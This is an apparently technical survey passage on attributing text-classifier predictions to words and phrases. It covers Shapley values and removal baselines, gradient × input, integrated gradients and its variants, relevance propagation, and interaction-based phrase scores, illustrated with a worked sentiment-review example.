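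Yang and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the scores directly from the text, as Rahulamathavan and colleagues did for LIME. The network takes less than 0.05 seconds per review and always gives the same scores for the same text, though those scores may be wrong. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* uses a similar network, called FastSHAP, and shifts its predictions so that they satisfy completeness. Because this shift guarantees a correct total, the total is not evidence that the network divided the credit correctly among the words.

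### Three meanings of absence

The uniqueness proof takes the value function as given, so it doesn't determine which removal function to use. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares three definitions of a feature's absence.

The simplest way to handle absent words is to replace each one with a fixed reference, such as an empty string or a mask token. Each word's score then measures how it changes the output compared with that reference. Chen and Guo used "financial statement" as the reference for "earnings", so a score of 0.05 means that "earnings" was slightly more positive than "financial statement", not that it was slightly positive in itself.

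References that look neutral can be arbitrary. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) describe two models that make the same predictions, but one codes men as 0 and the other codes them as 1. When both use zero as the reference for gender, being male gets a score of 0 in the first model and −10 in the second. A vector of zeros in place of a word's embedding can be arbitrary in the same way.

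Another option is to draw random substitutes from other texts and average the outputs. The score then measures the word's effect relative to that of a typical word. If the substitutes in the example review have an average weight of 0.1 in log-odds, every word's score falls by 0.1, just as the mask token's weight shifted every score.

The conditional definition replaces missing words only with substitutes that fit the words still present. The result is the output that a reader who knows the language and the classifier would expect after seeing those words. Suppose a classifier gives "tour" a weight of 3 and ignores "force", but the two words occur only together, in "tour de force". A reader who sees either word will expect an output of 3. If the reader expects 0 before seeing any words, each word gets a Shapley value of 1.5. If missing words are instead replaced with a fixed reference of weight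 zero, "tour" gets 3 and "force" gets 0.

So the conditional version can give credit to a word that the classifier doesn't use. This doesn't break the dummy axiom, because "force" does change the value function, but most people would take the axiom to mean that a word the model doesn't use gets no credit. Sundararajan and Najmi found this in practice with a linear model that predicted the progress of diabetes using only three of its ten features. The conditional version gave the other seven non-zero scores, while the version with a fixed reference gave them zero.

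A fixed reference or random substitutes are therefore better for finding out which words a classifier uses. The conditional version is better for finding out which words are informative about the prediction, and it keeps the inputs realistic. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) favours the conditional version because it gives explanations that can be interpreted using information theory.

Users can't tell from the name "SHAP" which version they have. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional version, then simplify it by assuming features are independent, which leads to random substitutes. If they also assume the model is linear, a single average reference is enough. According to Sarpong and Commey, KernelSHAP ignores dependence between features by default, so it doesn't compute the version in the original definition.

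Realistic substitutes can also distort the scores. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, studied a BERT classifier that labelled "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. One comparison measured the effect of "plot" without "confusing" by using "plot is fun but brief", which the classifier gave a 0.03 probability of being negative. Replacing "plot" with "practice" raised that probability to 0.51. "Plot" therefore appeared to count strongly against the negative label, although much of the difference came from "practice".

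Lu recommends substitutes that are uninformative about the label. With both random and conditional substitutes, "confusing" and "fun" usually ranked as the most influential words, but "plot" and "but" were often misranked. However, the ranking Lu treats as correct is less certain than the one for the example review, because researchers proposed possible rankings and Lu chose among them with numerical tests of faithfulness.

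### Fewer calls to a language model

Mindful Modeler estimates that computing Shapley values for a single output token takes at least a couple of hundred calls to a language model. Explaining a whole answer takes more, because each output token needs its own set of scores, one for each input token. Eight input tokens and six output tokens give 48 scores.

*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation needed for prompts that contain many long documents. It scores whole documents first, then the sentences in the important documents, and finally the words in the important sentences. It also speeds up the model itself, for example by checking whether a shortened prompt produces a previously seen answer before generating a new one. Word-level explanations took minutes instead of hours. However, a document with strong evidence on both sides could have a total score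 near zero, so the method would never examine its sentences.

*TextGenSHAP* also changes the formula so that it records increases in an answer's probability but counts decreases as zero. In the example review, "dull" would get 0 for "positive" and 0.179 for "negative". A user would have to look at the scores for both answers to see that "dull" is evidence against "positive".

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) tests a method on budgets of only 20, 40 or 60 calls. The method uses the results so far to choose which sentences to include in the next call. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, it identified important sentences better with 20 calls than SHAP did with 40. With 60 calls each, SHAP did nearly as well, and on news summaries the two were about equal from 40 calls onwards. The method fits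 a linear model to the combinations it chooses, so its scores are not Shapley values and the axioms don't apply to them. It also favours sentences that seem to support the answer, which makes it a doubtful choice for finding counter-evidence.

### Random answers and the axioms

The axioms assume that the same set of words always gives the same output. This is true, apart from tiny numerical differences, if we read the label probabilities from the model, but not if we score the text of an answer that the model generates by random sampling.

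Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, work out which axioms still hold when a model can answer the same prompt differently. Completeness depends on intermediate values cancelling, as they did when the probability went from 0.500 to 0.971. If two answers to the same shortened prompt differ, their values don't cancel, and the scores may not sum to the right total. Storing the first answer for each set of words and reusing it restores completeness. It also reduces the number of calls from about n × 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten features.

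According to Naudot and colleagues, symmetry and the dummy axiom hold even without stored answers. This is correct but not very useful. The dummy axiom, for example, applies only if the measured output is exactly the same with and without the word. When answers are random, even an irrelevant word will rarely meet that condition, so it will usually get a small score from noise alone. Storing the answers makes the scores consistent with one particular set of random answers, but it doesn't remove the noise. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing answers can make the model look less random than it is.

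They also tested a method that needs fewer calls. It computes Shapley values within a small window of neighbouring features and keeps everything outside the window in the prompt. With a window of three, it would need about 96 calls for fourteen words. The method violates completeness and symmetry. It would also miss the redundancy in the second review if the two phrases never fell within the same window, because one would always be present when the method removed the other.

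Repeating the whole calculation with new answers and averaging the scores reduces the noise. Because Shapley values are linear, the averaged scores are the Shapley values of the average output, and completeness still holds if each repetition stores its own answers. Chen and Guo averaged 30 runs when they asked GPT-5.2 to rate the risks that companies describe in their annual reports, on a scale from 0 to 10. They treated each section of the risk disclosure as one feature. The disclosure in Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report had six sections, so there were only 64 combinations.

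The bank's report received an average score of 10.0. Credit risks contributed 4.04 (95 per cent confidence interval 3.92 to 4.15), and market and liquidity risks contributed 2.75. Chen and Guo regard this as reasonable because the bank collapsed in March 2023, after rising interest rates and a rush of withdrawals. But GPT-5.2 dates from long after the collapse, and its training data may have included it. The narrow intervals show that the average is stable for this model with an empty text as the reference, not that the model assessed the risks correctly.

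Wells Fargo's 2024 report also received 10.0, the highest possible score. Because the attributions add up to 10 for both banks, they can't show which report describes more risk.

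## Gradient methods, from sensitivity to integrated gradients

Sampling Shapley values for the fourteen-word review took about 1,300 runs of the classifier. A gradient method can score every word after one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass uses backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, to compute the slope of the output with respect to every number in the input. The simplest methods use one set of these slopes, and integrated gradients averages many sets.

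### From hundreds of slopes to one score per word

A word can't change gradually but its embedding can, so gradient methods compute one slope for each number in the embedding, or 768 per token in BERT. As *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) points out, the dimensions of an embedding are not interpretable, so it is hard to say what the separate slopes mean. There are four common ways to combine them:

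- The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the slopes.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes.
- The mean averages the slopes with their signs.
- The dot product multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products. This is gradient × input.

Suppose the example classifier has embeddings of only two numbers, and a word's contribution to the log-odds is the first number minus half the second:

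| Word | Embedding | Slopes | L1 norm | L2 norm | Mean | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (2.5, −1) | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 1.12 | 0.25 | 3 |
| moving | (2, 0) | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 1.12 | 0.25 | 2 |
| dull | (−1, 1) | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 1.12 | 0.25 | −1.5 |
| but | (0.5, 1) | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 1.12 | 0.25 | 0 |

This classifier treats every embedding the same way, so the slopes, both norms and the mean are the same for every word. Only the dot product uses the word's own embedding, and it recovers the true weights. In BERT the slopes differ from token to token, so the norms differ too. But a norm still measures how sensitive the output is to a change at that position, not what the word there contributed.

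A norm stays the same if all the slopes change sign, so it can't be used to separate evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. The mean can be negative, but its sign only shows whether the output would rise if every number in the embedding rose by the same amount. In the table, "dull" has a positive mean. The sign of the dot product is more useful because it shows whether the output would fall or rise if the word's embedding shrank towards zero.

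The name of a score may not show whether the score has a sign. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022), "mean" is the average of the absolute slopes, so it has no sign. The paper also combines the gradient × input products with an L2 norm, which removes their signs. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) takes the absolute value of the dot product. Anyone looking for words that count against a prediction therefore needs to check the formula, or at least check that the software ever returns a negative score.

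Another problem is how to score a word that the tokenizer splits into pieces. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* uses the L1 norm or the squared L2 norm, because a word's score is then the sum of its tokens' scores. The dot product also has this property, unlike the plain L2 norm.

### Gradient × input as an approximation of deletion

Gradient × input follows from a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the output as a straight line near the current input. If a word has embedding e and slopes g, and we change the embedding by a small amount Δ, then

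f(e + Δ) ≈ f(e) + g · Δ

where the dot stands for the dot product. Replacing the embedding with a vector of zeros means that Δ = −e. Substituting this and rearranging gives

f(e) − f(0) ≈ g · e

The left-hand side is the leave-one-out attribution when removal means substituting a zero vector, and the right-hand side is gradient × input. One backward pass therefore approximates all fourteen deletions.

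The approximation is exact if the output really is a straight line in the embeddings, as the example classifier's log-odds are. The probability is not. Its slopes include the factor p(1 − p), which is only 0.028 for the full review:

| Word | Gradient × input | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.085 | 0.348 |
| moving | 0.057 | 0.153 |
| dull | −0.043 | −0.023 |

Deleting "superb" takes the log-odds from 3.5 to 0.5, where the curve is much steeper, so the initial slope underestimates the fall in probability. Deleting "dull" takes the log-odds from 3.5 to 5, where the curve is flatter, so the slope overestimates the rise. Gradient × input keeps the true ratio between the words because their scores share the factor of 0.028. But the scores add up to only 0.100, and they can be very small. In the second review, which contains "absolute triumph" and "pure joy", each phrase would get 0.0002.

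In a network with flat stretches, the gradient × input score can be exactly zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its slope is zero, so gradient × input gives x no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. They regard this as a violation of sensitivity, their basic requirement that a feature have a non-zero attribution if an input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the outputs differ.

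### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to meet this requirement. Instead of relying on the slope at the finished text, the method starts at a baseline, moves to the real input in a straight line and averages the slopes along the way. If xᵢ is one number in the input's embeddings and bᵢ is the matching number in the baseline, then

attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

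Here α is the fraction of the path covered, and the integral is the average slope over the path. A token's score is the sum of the attributions to the numbers in its embedding.

With a baseline of zero vectors, the path multiplies every embedding in the example review by α, which rises from 0 to 1. The log-odds are therefore 3.5α, and the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.028 along the path, with an average of 0.134. Multiplying the true weights by this average gives 0.403 for "superb", 0.269 for "moving" and −0.202 for "dull". These sum to 0.471, which equals the probability for the full review minus the baseline probability of 0.500.

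The Shapley values had the same sum but were slightly different, at 0.392, 0.258 and −0.179. Integrated gradients keeps the exact ratio of the weights because all the words appear together, so the slope of the curve is the same for every word at each point. It also handles the redundant praise in the second review, giving each phrase of praise 0.286 and "dull" −0.071.

The sum comes out right because of completeness, which has a short proof for any smooth model. Let h(α) be the model's output at α. By the chain rule, the rate at which h changes is

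h′(α) = the sum over all i of (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

with the slopes measured at α. Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right-hand side becomes the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left-hand side becomes h(1) − h(0), which is the output for the input minus the output for the baseline.

The proof does not require the path to be straight. Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives attributions with the same sum, though it may divide that sum differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with identical values and identical roles in the model. Shapley values, which average over many paths, also give such features equal scores.

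Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree sharply. For example, the output might be the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first number is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input, so integrated gradients gives it the whole output of 1. Shapley values give each number ½, because the output stays at 0 until both numbers have moved off 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

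They also applied the method to a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. Phrases such as "how many" had high attributions when the network predicted a number, as they should. But when it predicted that a question about two basketball players called for a yes or a no, the name "charles" had a high attribution, which suggests that the network had learned a coincidental pattern from its training data.

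### How many steps to take

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

attribution of xᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (1/m) × the sum for k = 1 to m of ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + (k/m)(x − b))

With a zero baseline and a single step, this is gradient × input. More steps bring the example's scores closer to the exact values:

| Steps | superb | moving | dull | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.057 | −0.043 | 0.100 |
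| 5 | 0.336 | 0.224 | −0.168 | 0.392 |
| 20 | 0.387 | 0.258 | −0.193 | 0.451 |
| 300 | 0.402 | 0.268 | −0.201 | 0.469 |
| exact | 0.403 | 0.269 | −0.202 | 0.471 |

The difference between the last column and the true total of 0.471 is the completeness gap, which a user can compute for any classifier by running it on the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the gap within 5 per cent, and they advise adding steps if it is larger. For a translation system they needed 100 to 1,000 steps. The gap also depends on where in each step the slope is measured. In the example, measuring it at the middle of each step instead of at the end would give a total of 0.471 with five steps, although a real network's slopes are less smooth than this curve.

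A small gap shows only that the scores add up to the right total, since errors in different words' scores can cancel. Even an accurately computed integral explains the prediction poorly if the baseline is poor. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) tested step counts and baselines on a RoBERTa model that scores how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. Using mask tokens as the baseline produced the smallest gaps but also the worst results in tests that removed the highlighted words. Results on those tests hardly changed beyond 50 steps, even though the gap kept shrinking until about 300.

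The gap is also hard to interpret when the input and the baseline have nearly the same output. Aghababaei and colleagues divide the gap by the difference between the two outputs, so a tiny numerical error can become a large percentage for a text that the model scores as almost neutral. For such texts, the gap in probability or log-odds is a better guide than the percentage.

### Choosing a baseline

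Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has an output near zero, so that the attributions account for almost the whole output. For image models they use a black image, and for text models they replace every embedding with a vector of zeros. They acknowledge that a zero vector is not a valid input to a text model, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

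For a two-class sentiment model, a baseline with a probability near 0.5 for "positive", or log-odds near 0, would be closer to an absence of evidence than one with a probability of 0, which the model classifies as clearly negative. An output near zero is therefore the wrong target if the output is a probability.

A baseline of mask tokens can make the attributions misleading. Suppose again that the example classifier has a leftover weight of 1 for the mask token. A baseline of fourteen masks then has log-odds of 14, or a predicted probability of almost 1 that the review is positive. The real review gets a lower probability than this supposedly empty text, so the attributions have to add up to −0.029. "Superb" gets 0.006, "dull" gets −0.007, and each neutral word gets −0.003. These scores are correct relative to the baseline, but they would mislead a reader who took them for evidence about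 the review.

Aghababaei and colleagues compared zero vectors, mask tokens, padding tokens and the average of the vocabulary's embeddings as baselines. They left special tokens, such as the one at the start of the text, unchanged in the baseline, so these tokens have zero attribution. The model's output was closest to zero with zero vectors at almost every text length, while padding tokens and the average embedding gave high outputs for long texts. They chose zero vectors, although padding tokens and the average embedding did about as well in the removal tests.

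*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes the opposite choice, starting from the mask token in a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. This is well justified because the mask regularly marks positions that hold no information during training. Models that predict one token after another have no such token, and zero vectors and padding are out-of-distribution for them. But the paper also describes the path from the mask to the real token as made up of states from the model's training, which seems wrong, since training includes masks and tokens but not mixtures of the two.

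If no single baseline is convincing, expected gradients averages the attributions over many baselines from the training data. According to Sarpong and Commey, it preserves completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baselines. The computation required grows with the number of baselines.

### Saturated stretches of the path

Integrated gradients includes slopes both from the part of the path where the output is still changing and from the part where it has levelled off. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured how much each part contributes in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. For 2,500 photographs, they split the path where the logit had completed 90 per cent of its total change. In one network, Inception-v3, this happened on average after only 28 per cent of the path.

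By completeness, the attributions from the saturated part of the path add up to only a tenth of the total. Ignoring sign, however, they were about 2.5 times as large overall as those from the first part, and 1.7 to 1.8 times as large in two other networks. This is because large positive and negative attributions cancel in the sum but remain visible in the heatmap. The two parts also highlighted different pixels, and the combined heatmap looked more like the one from the saturated part, which was noisier and did worse in tests that removed pixels.

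Saturation doesn't cause this problem in the example review. The probability completes 90 per cent of its rise in the first 71 per cent of the path. The rest of the path contributes exactly a tenth of every word's score, because the slopes stay in the same proportions along the whole path. In a deep network, those proportions can change once the output has levelled off.

Explaining log-odds removes the sigmoid's flattening, but Miglani and colleagues were already explaining logits, and other layers can level off too. This makes it more plausible that saturated logits hurt Kim and colleagues' image results. Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the output and the size of the slopes along the path. They suggest recomputing the scores from the steep part alone if much of the attribution comes from a flat stretch. They tested this only on images, but the plot takes little extra computation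 for text because integrated gradients already evaluates the model at these points.

### Points between words

A point halfway between the embedding of "superb" and a vector of zeros is usually not the embedding of any word, whereas a half-bright photograph is still a photograph. The classifier was trained only on actual words, so its training didn't determine its slopes at such a point. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) argues that the path from zero embeddings takes large language models so far from familiar inputs that artefacts of their internal circuits dominate the result and give early tokens too much weight. Its version of integrated gradients takes the L2 norm of each token's attributions, so it can't show counter-evidence either.

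Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. For each word in the text, their method works backwards towards the baseline:

1. Find the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor.
3. Wherever one of the anchor's numbers lies outside the range between the original word and the baseline, move it back inside. The result is the next point on the path.
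4. Repeat from the anchor until the path has the required number of points.

Step 3 makes each number in the embedding move in only one direction, so the sum of slopes times step lengths approximates the integral. Completeness holds even though the steps may differ in length. For step 2, Sanyal and Ren propose choosing either the neighbour that needs the smallest correction in step 3 or the one with the most numbers already in range.

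They measure success by the average distance from each point on the path to the nearest real word. On SST2, the second rule reduced this distance by 34 to 43 per cent for three models in the BERT family, though most of the points are still not real words. Being closer to real words also doesn't guarantee a better explanation. For BERT on SST2, the first rule left the points further from real words but did slightly better in tests that removed the highlighted words.

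*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) changes the search by first marking evenly spaced points on the straight line and then looking for words near each one, so that the path stays close to the line and its points don't bunch up near one end.

Even if every point were a real word, the text as a whole might still be nonsense, because each word moves along its path independently of the others. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) makes the same objection in genetics, where the method can turn every coordinate into a valid genotype and still produce a combination that no one has observed. In the example review, "superb", "moving" and "dull" might each become a different adjective halfway along the path, producing a sentence that no reviewer would write.

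Another variant, sequential integrated gradients, moves one word's embedding at a time from the mask token's embedding to its real value, leaving the rest of the text intact. This keeps the context realistic, but in tests by Aghababaei and colleagues it took about ten times as long as the ordinary method, 4.7 seconds instead of 0.45 for a very short text. The attributions of all the words also no longer sum to the usual total. Leave-one-out with a mask token is a simpler way to get the same scores. By completeness along each word's path, the attributions of the numbers in its embedding sum to the output with the word minus the output with a mask in its place.

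### New paths and new weights

Methods from 2026 still change the path or the weight of each point on it, but few of them help with text. Kim and colleagues build their coarse-to-fine path by using a singular value decomposition to split the difference between input and baseline into components, then adding the largest first. They prove that each point on the path retains as much of the difference as a given level of complexity allows, but they say this doesn't make the attributions faithful. They add that nobody derived the straight line from a guarantee of faithfulness either.

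In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) average the attributions over many baselines on the straight line between the original baseline and the input. If the baselines are spread evenly, this is the same as multiplying the slope at each point by the fraction of the way that point lies from the original baseline to the input, so slopes near the input count most. They prove that random noise in the slopes then causes a third as much variance in the attributions as in standard integrated gradients, and confirm this on three small functions with artificial noise.

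However, the attributions also shrink. For a linear model they fall by half, while the typical noise falls only to 58 per cent of its previous level, so the noise is larger relative to the scores. In the example review, their sum falls from 0.471 to 0.160. The weights are also larger towards the end of the path, where Miglani and colleagues found the noisiest slopes. The method may still help where the noise is concentrated near the baseline, but the variance result alone doesn't show that its explanations are better.

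*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a useful way to compare such methods. The output changes a little at each step along the path, and each method divides that change among the features. Integrated gradients divides it roughly in proportion to the slopes, while a method called IDGI divides it in proportion to the squared slopes. Squares are never negative, so whenever the output rises, every feature that affects it gets positive credit. If we treat each word in the example review as one feature, IDGI gives "superb" 0.278, "moving" 0.123 and "dull" 0.069. These scores add up to the correct total, but the one negative word is counted as support for "positive", so a method can satisfy completeness and still fail to show counter-evidence.

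### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards through the network, but it passes back shares of the output instead of slopes. It starts with the score of the class to be explained. Each neuron then divides its share among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

share of neuron i = the sum over neurons j in the next layer of (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × share of neuron j

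Here xᵢ is the value of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j, and zⱼ is the total input to neuron j. *FIND* (2020) explains that software adds a small number to zⱼ to keep the division stable, and that a word's score is the sum of the shares that reach its embedding. The shares in every layer add up to the original score, except for what the network's constant terms absorb. For a linear model, the shares equal the leave-one-out attributions obtained by replacing each feature with zero.

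Transformers need extra rules because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text, the attention weights and the vectors they average. One set of rules treats the attention weights as constants and gives the vectors all the credit. Another, AttnLRP, splits the credit equally between them and passes the weights' half back through the softmax. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* proves that software can compute both versions as gradient × input on a slightly modified network. For example, to halve the credit for a product, the software treats half of the product as a constant when it computes the gradient. This approach ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the specialised software for AttnLRP.

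Relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks that always produce the same output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this for AttnLRP's rule with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the three numbers get scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each number 8 in both networks. For BERT on two sentiment datasets, You and colleagues found that the version of relevance propagation that treats attention weights as constant agreed better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did, especially when they applied it to the middle and later layers. Better agreement is an advantage only where leave-one-out is itself a good guide, so we can conclude little from this result about texts with redundant evidence.

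Later methods change what is sent backwards through the model. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) sends back the vector that represents the answer token and compares the result with each word's embedding. This takes one forward and one backward pass, but users have to choose how to weight the routes through the attention layers, and the treatment of the softmax breaks completeness.

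Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions of LRP ignore the signals that encode each token's position. In models that add a position vector to each embedding, part of the credit belongs to the position, and the total is wrong without it. Their method calculates this part and adds it to the token's score. But the final score counts only positive contributions, so a word like "dull" can never appear as evidence against the prediction.

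## From word scores to phrases, and choosing which to show

The methods described so far mostly give each word its own score, but a classifier can respond to a phrase in a way that separate word scores can't express. Suppose a new classifier gives these outputs for the review "Not bad" and its shortened copies:

| Words present | Log-odds of "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 |
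| not | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| bad | −2 | 0.119 |
| not, bad | 1 | 0.731 |

Each word alone counts against "positive", but together they count for it. The interaction between two words is their joint effect minus their separate effects, which here is 1 − (−0.5) − (−2) = 3.5.

"Not" changes the log-odds by −0.5 if we add it first and by 3 if we add it after "bad", so its Shapley value is the average, 1.25. "Bad" changes them by −2 if we add it first and by 1.5 if we add it after "not", so its Shapley value is −0.25. The two scores add up to the correct total of 1 because each word gets half of the interaction.

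A reader who saw only these scores would probably conclude that "not" is praise and that "bad" hardly matters. They would expect log-odds of −0.25 after deleting "not", but the classifier gives −2. After deleting "bad", they would expect 1.25, but the classifier gives −0.5 and predicts "negative". An additive classifier with weights of 1.25 and −0.25 would have the same Shapley values, so the reader can't tell from the scores which classifier produced them. Leave-one-out scores "not" at 3 and "bad" at 1.5, which makes both words look like praise.

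For two words i and j in a longer text x, the interaction is

f(x) − f(x without i) − f(x without j) + f(x without both)

Testing all 91 pairs in a fourteen-word review takes 106 runs of the classifier. The output f should be the log-odds, because saturation creates interactions in the probability even when the classifier is additive. In the example review, "superb" and "moving" have an interaction of zero in log-odds but −0.287 in probability.

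### Adding, removing and grouping

The simplest way to score a span is to add up the scores of its words. For "Not bad" as a whole text, the sum of the Shapley values is correct. For a span inside a longer text, it depends on how the method divided any interaction between the span and its surroundings. Take the classifier that adds 3 to the log-odds only if "tour", "de" and "force" are all present. The span "de force" can get five different scores:

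| Method | Score of "de force" |
|---|---|
| Add the leave-one-out scores of the two words | 6 |
| Remove the span from the full text | 3 |
| Add the Shapley values of the two words | 2 |
| Compute a Shapley value with the span as one unit | 1.5 |
| Compare the span alone with the empty text | 0 |

The last four are reasonable answers to different questions. The score of 6 counts the same interaction twice, and removing the span as a unit avoids this. A fourteen-word review has only 105 spans, so it is practical to remove each one in turn. But removal still misses redundant evidence outside the span, as it did with "absolute triumph" and "pure joy".

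The SHAP library's partition method, PartitionSHAP, computes Shapley values over a hierarchy of groups. It splits the text into two spans, divides the credit between them, then repeats this within each span. With a balanced hierarchy, the number of model runs grows roughly with the square of the text's length instead of doubling with every word. According to *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, the method gives every token in a span the same score. If it stopped at "not bad", each word would get 0.5, and the difference between their individual scores would be lost.

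The scores also depend on the hierarchy. If the first split separates "tour" from "de force", "tour" gets 1.5 and the other two words get 0.75 each. If it separates "tour de" from "force", "force" gets 1.5 instead. Ordinary Shapley values give each word 1.

### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed a method that scores a phrase from inside the network. They worked with LSTMs, networks that update a running state as they read each word. Contextual decomposition splits every internal value into β, the part that comes only from the chosen phrase, and γ, which includes everything else and any interaction between the phrase and other words. Leaving aside constant terms, it follows these rules:

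- A linear layer processes β and γ separately.
- When the network multiplies two values, (β₁ + γ₁) × (β₂ + γ₂), only β₁β₂ belongs to the phrase.
- When the network applies a curved function such as tanh, the phrase gets ½ [tanh(β) + tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ)], which is its effect averaged over the two orders of adding β and γ.

The final weights turn β into the phrase's contribution to the logit. Ideally, the method would give "not" −0.5, "bad" −2 and "not bad" 1 for our example, and subtracting the first two scores from the third would recover the interaction of 3.5. Murdoch and colleagues used this subtraction to study negation in SST, the film review collection SST2 comes from. The interactions differed clearly between phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and phrases such as "isn't very interesting". When they computed interactions with leave-one-out instead, the two groups overlapped around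 zero.

Another test used reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. Adding up integrated gradients scores gave a negative total for 87 per cent of the positive phrases. Contextual decomposition separated positive from negative phrases best, with a score of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain gradients scored 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33.

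This test assumes that the LSTM assigns phrases the same sentiment as the people who labelled them did. The baseline may also explain part of the 87 per cent. Murdoch and colleagues used a row of full stops as the baseline, and if the network classified that row as positive, every total would shift downwards.

Contextual decomposition only approximates a word's effect. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that it can't compute the exact effect because the parts interact non-linearly. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, object that a phrase's score is meant to be separate from its context but still depends on it. This dependence comes from the tanh rule, which gives a phrase with a β of 1 a score of 0.48 when γ is 1 but only 0.40 when γ is 2.

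### Sampling the context

Jin and colleagues propose a method called sampling and occlusion, which averages over different surroundings:

score of a phrase = the average over sampled contexts of f(context with the phrase) − f(context with padding in place of the phrase)

A language model supplies the contexts by replacing the words near the phrase. For "bad" in "Not bad", suppose it puts "not" before "bad" in one of ten samples and a neutral word in the other nine. Removing "bad" has an effect of 1.5 in the first case and −2 in the others, so the average score is −1.65. This is close to the effect of "bad" alone. Leave-one-out gives 1.5 because it always keeps "not".

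Jin and colleagues compared the methods on BERT and SST2. They correlated the word scores with the weights of a linear model and the phrase scores with people's sentiment ratings:

| Method | Correlation for words | Correlation for phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Removal as a unit | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| GradSHAP, a form of integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.63 | 0.66 |

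Contextual decomposition did much worse here than on LSTMs, where its correlation for phrases was 0.47. GradSHAP, an additive method, still came close to sampling and occlusion for phrases, so adding word scores is not always a poor choice.

The comparison favours methods that average over contexts. A linear model gives a word the same weight in every text, and the raters' scores don't describe BERT. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that removing the influence of context shifts the question to the model's general behaviour. Their score for "bad" therefore describes the word's usual effect. To explain this review, the user also needs the score of "not bad" and the interaction. With the 20 samples per phrase that Jin and colleagues used, scoring all 105 spans of a fourteen-word review would take about 4,200 runs.

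### Finding interactions in long texts

Interactions can involve more than two words, and the words need not be neighbours. A text of 100 words has about 79 million sets of up to five words, too many to test one by one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids testing them all by assuming that only a few sets matter. In one of its examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words mark "never" and "fails" as positive, although masking "never" alone turns the prediction negative.

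SPEX uses a Fourier transform to express the classifier's output for each masked copy as a sum of terms, one for each set of words. Each term's sign depends on whether the copy keeps an odd or even number of the words in its set. For "Not bad", the pair's term has a magnitude of 0.875, a quarter of the interaction. Shapley values depend only on the terms for sets with an odd number of words, so the pair's term doesn't affect them.

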